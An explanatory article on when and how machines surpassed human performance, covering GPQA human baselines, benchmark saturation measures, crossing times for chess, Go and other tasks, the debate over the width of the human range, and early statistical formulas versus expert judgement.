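# Where Machines Have Surpassed People: Which Tasks, in What Order and by What Methods

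## What it means for a machine to surpass people at a task

Machines have outperformed people at particular mental tasks since the 1950s, when simple statistical formulas began to beat trained professionals at some kinds of prediction. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2015 a Microsoft program sorted photographs into a thousand categories with a lower error rate than that recorded for people. In 2024 machines surpassed people at answering hard graduate-level science exam questions. Robots still fail at most household chores, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI systems compare with human experts.

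People have drawn general lessons from this history: that the early successes came from simple methods, that what people find hard is easy for machines, and that experts can tell at which task machines will next surpass people. Testing these lessons requires dates, and the date on which a machine surpassed people depends a good deal on which people it is compared with, what exactly the task is, and who sets the terms of the comparison.

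### Tasks, tests and the people in the comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other and with people. A reading benchmark tests only a narrow part of reading. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes one called SQuAD 2.0, in which a person or program answers questions about Wikipedia articles by marking the stretch of text that answers the question or saying that the text doesn't contain an answer. Hardly anyone reads for that purpose. A program that outscores people on SQuAD is better at marking stretches of text. Concluding that it also reads better is a further inference, which fails if the program relies on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the test but not when someone poses the task differently. In chess the test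 and the task are nearly the same, since both consist of winning games.

A milestone is the first time a machine does better than a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. Those people's score is the human baseline. Researchers usually take it from one of four groups: people who have never practised the task, people who do it at an ordinary level, experts, or the best in the world. The human range is the span from a beginner's performance to the best human's.

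A machine can remain within the range of human skill for years. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the program Loki played better than the average person in 1997, but no program was unbeatable until Cepheus in 2015, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project that traced five tasks. There are therefore at least two possible dates for when machines surpassed people at the game, eighteen years apart. The 1997 date is also less certain, because programmers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, and few measured how an ordinary player would have done.

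Fields differ in which people a machine must beat to be called "superhuman". Declerck and colleagues point out that Deep Blue had to beat Kasparov, and IBM's quiz program Watson had to beat two of the strongest *Jeopardy!* champions, whereas language researchers often settle for a loosely defined "human baseline" from whoever was available.

### One benchmark, several dates

GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, is better documented than most benchmarks, but it still provides no single answer to whether machines have surpassed people. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Specialists wrote the questions so that a search engine would help little.

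David Rein, GPQA's lead author, explained in a post on NYU's website how the team obtained the human scores. The budget allowed about 30 minutes for writing each question, and about 15 minutes each for two other experts in the same field and three skilled people from outside it to try answering it. But the outsiders spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000. The experts got 65% right, while the outsiders, who could use the web freely, got 34%, a figure that *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) repeats.

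People also cite a figure of 74% for the experts. The team read the experts' answers and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert had admitted or described a mistake. Adding a quarter of the missing 35%, about 9 points, to the experts' 65% gives 74%, though no expert scored that. In the post, Rein treats 74% as an estimate of how many questions have a sound answer, and so as a limit on what a high score can mean, because a model that keeps improving past it may be getting better at predicting the question writers' errors.

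Both figures cover every question the team collected, before any filtering. AI developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which both experts agreed with the question's writer, or one agreed and the other made a clear mistake. Selecting questions this way raises the experts' score, so the 65% does not apply to the subset, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking of models, prints that figure alongside it. OpenAI avoided the problem by recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress.

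The machines in this comparison are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). That was already above the outsiders' score. The experts stayed ahead for ten months, until OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1 and an early version of it, o1-preview, in September 2024. Only o1-preview was available to the public at the time.

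| Human group | Human score | A model above it | Date of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with the web | 34% | GPT-4, 39% | November 2023 |
| Experts, all questions collected | 65% | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
| PhDs recruited by OpenAI, Diamond questions | just under 70% | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
| Experts, with admitted slips credited | 74% | o1, 77.3% | September 2024, before o1's release |

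These model scores from 2024 are based on one answer per question. Scored that way, o1-preview fell just short of 74%, but it passed that mark with 78.3% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Scores also varied by subject. With single answers, o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry, slightly below even the lowest expert figure (which pools all three sciences, so the comparison is loose). OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

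The same machine can also get different scores on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times, got an average of 55%, and attributed the difference to test settings. Such gaps do not seem typical. When Epoch AI later compared eight developers' figures with its own runs, none differed significantly. For GPT-5, the developer's figure was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%.

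By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' ranking, 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Nobody assembled the world's best physicists, chemists and biologists to take the test, so GPQA can't show when, or whether, machines surpassed them.

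### Conditions that change the verdict

The time allowed is the condition that most clearly reverses a result. In one set of research-engineering tasks, which Margondai and colleagues cite from a 2025 survey, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours each, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents can work for longer, but any comparison of the two on such work still has to include the time allowed.

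The tools people are allowed to use can matter as much. An AI system built by a team with ties to Microsoft correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. However, the physicians were generalists, and the organisers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. Margondai and colleagues consider the result meaningful but give it less weight for those reasons. It seems fair to call it a milestone, but only for beating generalists who worked from memory on cases selected for being extreme, not for beating doctors at diagnosis in general.

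A version of o1 with extra training in programming got either a middling or an outstanding result at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, depending on how many submissions it was allowed. It had the usual ten hours to solve the contest's six problems. With the 50 submissions per problem that contestants get, it scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the first score is a fair comparison with the contestants, though the second is still informative about settings where wrong answers carry no penalty and a checker is available.

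Whether a machine surpasses people also depends on what each side knows beforehand. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about pictures, drawn from ten benchmarks, under four conditions. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. Each question had two options. Online participants averaged 66.9% accuracy when they saw the picture briefly without knowing the question, and 81.0% when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the brief condition without the question, and six beat the people who had both the question and unlimited time.

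Comparisons between machines and people often omit cost entirely. Margondai and colleagues discuss a widely repeated claim that models finish professional assignments about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. The claim is based only on the cost of running the model and leaves out the human work of writing the instructions, checking the output and fitting it into the rest of the work.

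Whether a machine surpasses people can also depend on whether it is judged by its average or its worst performance. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, put test questions to nine models in 24 versions that differed in wording, examples or settings but not in meaning. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. On judging whether film reviews were favourable, every model averaged between 95 and 97%, while consistency ranged from 81 to 94%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models one point apart in average score were consistent 78% and 56% of the time. Across the whole experiment, models were generally more consistent where their averages were higher, so the average is still useful. But the study covered only models with openly available weights, and agreement among answers is a weak test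 where a rare mistake could do serious harm. Strong models still make such rare mistakes. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one question from a set of school arithmetic problems, though people get that question wrong too.

### How good the human scores are

All of this assumes that the human baseline is sound. Declerck and colleagues checked that assumption for language benchmarks in 2023, when programs led people on six of the eight benchmarks the researchers charted. The best programs beat the human baseline on six of the ten language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE.

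In nearly every SuperGLUE task, programs answered the full set of questions while people answered only a sample. In several tasks the sample was just 100 questions, which for one task was 3% of the full set. The people were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody recorded their pay. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One item asked what changes the motion of a moving object, and the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses a point on that item, while a program that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key may gain one. Rein expected the same effect among the highest scores on GPQA.

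At least one flaw favoured people, because on most of the tasks the human score came from a majority vote among several workers, and a vote is usually more accurate than the typical voter. Declerck and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence could not show whether people or machines were ahead. That seems right for the programs of 2023, most of which were tuned to one benchmark at a time.

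Record-keeping has not obviously improved since. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people behind it. Only one mentioned a time limit for the human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Such omissions can hide human scores that are too high or too low. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' own participants reached only 60.6% in their best condition, where guessing would earn 50%. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on the fixed-size display, and they advise against treating this result as the limit of human ability. Six models scored higher than people in that condition, but some may have done so only because the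 display made details hard for people to see.

### The methods

Machines have reached these milestones by different methods. A fixed formula combines a few measurements, using the same weights for every case. Game-tree search chooses a move by working through the possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to, as Deep Blue did. In self-play, a program improves by training on games against itself, without human games to copy. Supervised learning fits a program to examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them. Language models, the most recent of these methods, are first trained to predict text. One model can then attempt chemistry questions, programming contests and many other tasks, whereas earlier programs each handled a single task.

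## Records of milestones and the time taken to cross the human range

Several groups have collected the milestone dates needed to compare these methods. Some traced one task from the first program that attempted it to the first that beat the best people. Others gathered scores on dozens of benchmarks, often without considering how a beginner would do. The groups also borrowed from each other, so two collections may agree because they used the same source.

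### The main collections

Between 2018 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to progress, published histories of AI performance on individual tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the first attempt, the first program as good as a human beginner, and the first program better than the best person. Some of the evidence is weak. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* draws mostly on Wikipedia and describes its data as "somewhat unreliable" because Wikipedia's accounts conflicted. *Range of human performance*, the index to the histories, has not changed since October 2022.

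The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, launched its collection in 2017 because no single place showed which AI problems were solved, nearly solved or still very hard. It also wanted to know which kinds of AI would need legal and political attention. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) lists problems such as reading comprehension, along with ways of measuring each one and the dated scores of particular programs. Eckersley and Nasser merged eight earlier collections and searched research papers to fill the gaps. A problem could be listed even if nobody had found a way to measure it. The later collections consist of benchmarks, so they can't include such problems. EFF stopped updating its list after 2017.

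Stanford University's first AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field, used EFF's data that same year, according to Stanford News (2017). EFF merged eight collections, including a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who also relied on it when she wrote AI Impacts' history of Go.

A 2021 chart by Douwe Kiela and colleagues shows scores on well-known benchmarks rising towards the human score and past it. They redrew it in 2023 in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, and the benchmarks they added were all language benchmarks. The copy of their data in Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) covers 1998 to 2023.

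Ott and colleagues covered 3,765 benchmarks in 2022, far more than anyone else mentioned here. They described how progress levels off, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that Ott's team set no numerical test for when a benchmark is saturated.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is much smaller but more recent, and charts 11 benchmarks against human scores from 2012 to 2025. By 2025 the best models had reached or approached the human score on GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics, but remained below it on operating a computer. The report also warns that between 2% and 42% of the questions on nine widely used benchmarks are invalid. This may be an overstatement, because the chart behind it labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of correct hits among the 50 items that a method ranks highest. If the label is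 right, the 42% applies to the 50 questions ranked most suspect in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and is little evidence about the rest of the set.

### Scores on a human scale

A score of 85% can be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. To put several benchmarks on one chart, Kiela and colleagues rescaled each so that the first score and the human score fall at fixed points. With the first score at 0 and the human score at 100, the formula is:

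scaled score = 100 × (score − starting score) ÷ (human score − starting score)

Their version runs from −1 to 0 and Our World in Data's runs from −100 to 0, so the axis labels differ but the curve has the same shape.

In ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest in which Microsoft's program passed the human score in 2015, the time taken to cross the human range depends heavily on the starting point. A program gets five guesses per photograph and is correct if one of them matches the label. The human score is 94.9%. The best program's accuracy was 71.8% in 2010, 84.7% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

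| Year | Accuracy | Scaled, starting from 2010 | Scaled, starting from 2012 | Percentage of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71.8% | 0 | – | 76% |
| 2012 | 84.7% | 56 | 0 | 89% |
| 2015 | 95.5% | 103 | 106 | 101% |

Between 2012 and 2015 the curve rises by 47 points if it starts from the 2010 score and by 106 points if it starts from the 2012 score, although the programs and their accuracy are the same. Kiela and colleagues start from the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the slope depends partly on how good programs already were when the benchmark came out. If they were already strong, the starting score is close to the human score and every later gain looks large.

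The last column follows the AI Index, which divides each year's best score by the human score. This method needs no starting point, but it makes weak programs look better than they are. On GPQA Diamond, a program that only guessed would score about a third of the human level.

### When a benchmark stops separating models

Akhtar and colleagues define benchmark saturation without any human score, because models can still differ clearly on a benchmark after they have all passed people, and can score alike before any of them has. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and are near the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnant if the best models score alike but have room to improve.

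To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. They use the result, R, to compute an index S = exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. They call saturation high when S is at least 0.7.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The standard error is then about 4.4 points and the index about 0.82, which counts as saturated. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the index close to zero.

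So the number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on a choice that reasonable people could make differently. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category.

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that large AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, consisted only of text, and had clear scoring and up-to-date public results. They then added some widely cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps, which brought the sample to 60. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation.

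Common precautions against saturation made little difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four secret ones. It also didn't matter whether models chose from given options or wrote their own answers. Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated, mostly because they were newer, by 16 months on average.

Age and size had the most consistent effects when the researchers considered all the properties together. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks lasted longer, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index in the formula. The most useful finding for test designers is probably that benchmarks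 written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The 29 saturated benchmarks can't be counted as 29 milestones, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored around 30% could therefore produce a high index value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a new kind of model may cause scores to spread out again.

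### Crossing times for seven tasks

AI Impacts asked how long machines take to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. The table gives AI Impacts' dates for six tasks and the dates from *AI Performance on Human Tasks* for limit poker.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | about 49 |
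| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the top-ranked player | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
| Limit hold'em poker | 1997, better than average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

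The chess figure takes 2006 as its end date, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) argues that one match does not show which side is stronger overall, so it uses Elo ratings, which rate players by their results against each other. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 at the time and above every human rating up to 2020. The start date is less well supported, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source.

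The program AlphaGo played only three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore uses a later version, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the later one would win more than half. This assumes that odds multiply, so that the later version's 8 to 1 odds of beating the May version would cancel out Ke's 8 to 1 odds of beating the May version.

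In draughts, AI Impacts infers from a television demonstration that a program in 1956 "weakly" seems to have been at least a beginner. A later program, Chinook, became champion without ever beating Marion Tinsley, the best player in the world. They drew six games, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill.

The dates for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, are less certain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on conversations with people who write programs for the game. The end date is when the program AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0 who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa labels this "superhuman" in a table but claims only a high professional level in the text. The two dates also come from different games, the original StarCraft and StarCraft II.

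Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by high blood sugar, and specialists detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018) gives the crossing time as about ten years, but its dates are twenty years apart. Those dates also cover only the top of the human range, since the 1996 program already caught 88% of diseased eyes, compared with an average of 82% for specialists. It correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with 95% for the specialists. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% of diseased eyes and cleared 93.4% of healthy ones. Not all later products have matched this. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images, in which the systems caught between 51% and 86% of cases and most did no better than human graders.

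Labelling photographs, the only one of these tasks in which machines crossed the human range quickly, has the weakest human baseline. For the untrained level, AI Impacts used five people, made up of its researchers and a few friends, who scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. For the trained level, it used the better of two people who had studied the categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that person's error rate as average human performance and halves it to get a superhuman level, which machines reached in 2017.

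### How wide the human range is

These crossing times bear on a disagreement about how suddenly AI might overtake people in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, and that it seems large only because people are used to comparing themselves with each other. Scott Alexander (2017) writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that, on this view, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

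AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the main argument for this view, which is that human brains are nearly identical in design, so an engineer who could build the dullest would need few changes to build the sharpest. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a genetic explanation for why that inference fails. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. They impair a brain much as breaking random parts impairs a machine, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brain.

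AI Impacts reports that machines took decades to go from a weak human level to the best human level in chess, Go and draughts. It acknowledges that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence might progress differently.

Alexander had believed Yudkowsky's argument and also found the data convincing, so he looked for ways to reconcile them. He thought mutations explained why people differ, but not why those differences should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

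He also considered the possibility that people are bad at chess. The brain did not evolve for it, and a beginner may use as little of its power as someone doing arithmetic on a gaming computer with a calculator built out of blocks inside a game. The human range in chess would then start near the bottom of what is possible. But people are well equipped for driving, and self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst drivers and the best.

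Perhaps machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and average out to a human level. Alexander found it suspicious that the average should land within the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets or in political charm. This selection effect, a pattern created by which cases people recorded, could account for much of what puzzled him.

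Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the dullest person might score 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the progress from mouse to Einstein would then fall within the human range. His only evidence was a rough comparison of brain sizes, and he seemed surprised to find the idea plausible.

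The two sides are partly measuring different things. A beginner at Go differs from a champion mostly in years of practice, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns differences between brains. If everyone trained as hard as professionals do, the range would shrink, and machines would cross it in less time. Calendar years are also a poor measure of how hard a crossing is, because computers became faster and the number of people working on each problem changed. Both sides assume that minds can be ranked on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies this assumption behind many predictions about AI. The crossing times are good evidence that a program built for one game need not improve quickly from beginner to champion, but much weaker evidence about a system that can attempt almost any task.

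### Whether crossings have sped up since 2020

Language models allow a closer test of Yudkowsky's claim, because one model can take exams in many subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines results from many benchmarks to rate the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a common scale. The researchers say they chose a single number for simplicity, and concede that no single number can fully capture what a model can do.

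General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on this scale by treating them as models. A straight line through the scores of the leading models passes average people in December 2022, educated people from outside the subject in February 2024, and experts in May 2025, and is projected to reach the top human performers in October 2027. By this estimate, machines took about two and a half years to get from average to expert and will need almost five to get from average to the top, compared with a single day in Alexander's illustration and 49 years in chess.

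These dates rest on only two to four human scores for most groups. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, one doctoral student in computer science represents educated outsiders and one three-time Olympiad gold medallist represents top performers. The Lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, which their designers had made easy for people and hard for machines. With those eight included, average people scored higher than experts, mainly because the average people had mostly taken the easy tests. The dates therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions.

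*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* finds that, wherever a comparison was possible, models overtook good 13- to 14-year-old students in 2023 and 2024. Margondai and colleagues estimate that recent models have typically gone from well below expert level to matching experts in one to two years. On GPQA, models went from beating skilled non-experts to beating experts in ten months.

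Kiela and colleagues argue that machines now solve benchmarks much sooner after their release. Models reached the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder replacement even faster. But this time doesn't measure how long machines take to cross the human range, because their first scores on a new benchmark may be near the human score or far below it.

Machines seem to be crossing the human range faster than before on written questions with definite answers. The speedup is hard to estimate because the older figures come mainly from games and measure the time to reach the best player in the world, while most of the newer ones come from exams and measure the time to reach an ordinary expert. Photograph labelling, which is more like an exam than a game, took only three years, well before 2020. Machines have yet to surpass people on some tasks. Stanford HAI reports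 that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50% of the time, against 90% for people, and that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

### What the collections leave out

The largest omission from these collections is tasks that nobody has made a test for. AI Impacts has an entry on handling physical objects, but it is based on the researchers' impression and one expert's estimate. The collections include very little work that takes months or whose quality people disagree about. The evidence on which kinds of task machines mastered first therefore comes mainly from tasks that were convenient to score.

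Many tests also lack a usable human score, so researchers use another threshold instead. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks from the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted 27 as solved because a model had reached 80% on them. But 80% is above the expert score on GPQA and below the trained human score on ImageNet, so this rule can't show when models passed people on either test.

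Some benchmarks are missing from the record because they never attract many results. Akhtar and colleagues' main sample, for example, excludes benchmarks that do not appear in five developers' reports. Others are left out because their scores stop changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that the team behind an earlier AI Index analysed about 50 benchmarks and printed just over 20, omitting some because scores had barely moved. Scores can stay flat because models have reached the ceiling or because they are stuck well below it, and readers of the printed report could not tell which had happened to the missing benchmarks.

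Deveci and Ataman found that developers also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it and move on to newer ones. Of the 25 benchmarks in their collection with scores still below 80%, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Such a collection has few old tests that machines still fail, and it is hard to know how many it would have if developers had kept reporting results on every test they once used.

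## Fixed formulas and game-playing programs

Most of these collections begin with games or benchmarks, so they omit the earlier statistical formulas that predicted outcomes for students, prisoners or patients. A clerk could apply these formulas without a computer.

### Formulas against expert judgement

The usual formula is a weighted sum, which multiplies each of a few measurements by a weight and adds the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the GRE admissions test and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants at the time scored between about 500 and 800 on the test and had averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant. A simple remedy is to convert each number to its position within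 its range before adding.

| Applicant | Test score, rescaled | Grades, rescaled | Total, equal weights | Total, test counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 and 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 1.97 |
| 680 and 3.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The second applicant scores higher if the weights are equal, but the first scores slightly higher if the test counts double. Statisticians normally choose the weights by regression, which finds the ones that would have best predicted past outcomes.

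The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence on such formulas in a 1954 book. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one defined relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, a return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, so Meehl was careful about how widely the result applied. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) explains that the single exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

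One of Meehl's cases concerned 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. Counsellors predicted each student's first-term grades from an interview, personality scores, aptitude tests and an eight-page form. A clerk entered the student's high-school rank and an aptitude score into a formula. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated at 0.69 with the actual grades and the formula's at 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, whereas Grove and Meehl call the men's result a significant win for the formula. The earlier reading seems safer because there were only 73 men, but even a tie is surprising, since the counsellors had interviewed the students.

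The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons and counted how many were favourable. This tally's predictions of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, who could also decline to judge doubtful cases. These results are too mixed to date the milestone to the 1920s. The data favoured the formula more clearly in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff, though many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions.

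Grove and four colleagues later combined 136 such studies in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000 and summarised by Grove and Meehl. The studies covered outcomes from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. Formulas did clearly better in 64 studies, people did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. A clear difference meant one about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most studies the people had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the people. The eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common, and people's experience and training made little difference.

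Formulas beat professionals in nearly half of the studies and seldom lost. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should also count for the formula because it is cheaper. That makes sense for an admissions office deciding which to use, but a tie doesn't show that the formula surpassed the professionals.

### Why the weights hardly matter

Dawes showed that the formula could be cruder still. With his colleague Bernard Corrigan, he took data from earlier studies and compared people's predictions with those of several formulas, including ones with equal weights. These are the correlations for the four comparisons that used real outcomes:

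| Prediction | People | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon students, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did at least as well as people on average, as long as each weight had the right sign. This is because different weighted sums of the same measurements tend to rank cases alike. If two measurements X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. If X and Y tend to rise together, as test scores and grades usually do, the correlation is higher.

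Regression can produce bad weights when the sample is small. Dawes writes that it may need 15 or 20 cases per measurement before it beats equal weights on new cases. Regression did better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, but worse in the grade studies, which had 90 students and 10 measurements.

Two things weaken the committee's correlation of 0.19 as evidence. Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use. The committee had also rejected the applicants it liked least, so its ratings of the remaining ones varied less, which tends to lower any correlation. The psychiatric comparison is better evidence because it shows how the best individuals did. Five of its 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the regression formula.

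Dawes's most famous formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes the first test, in which all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with two of the 30 happy ones. He warns that couples should rate their relationship before they start counting, because the count may change their minds. Consistent with that warning, the formula's correlation with couples' ratings was 0.40 in Oregon but 0.81 in a Texas study that collected the ratings after the counting. No marriage counsellor competed against the formula, so these results don't show whether a machine surpassed one.

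Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A regression formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. The formula therefore surpassed the doctors only at combining the features, which they still had to record.

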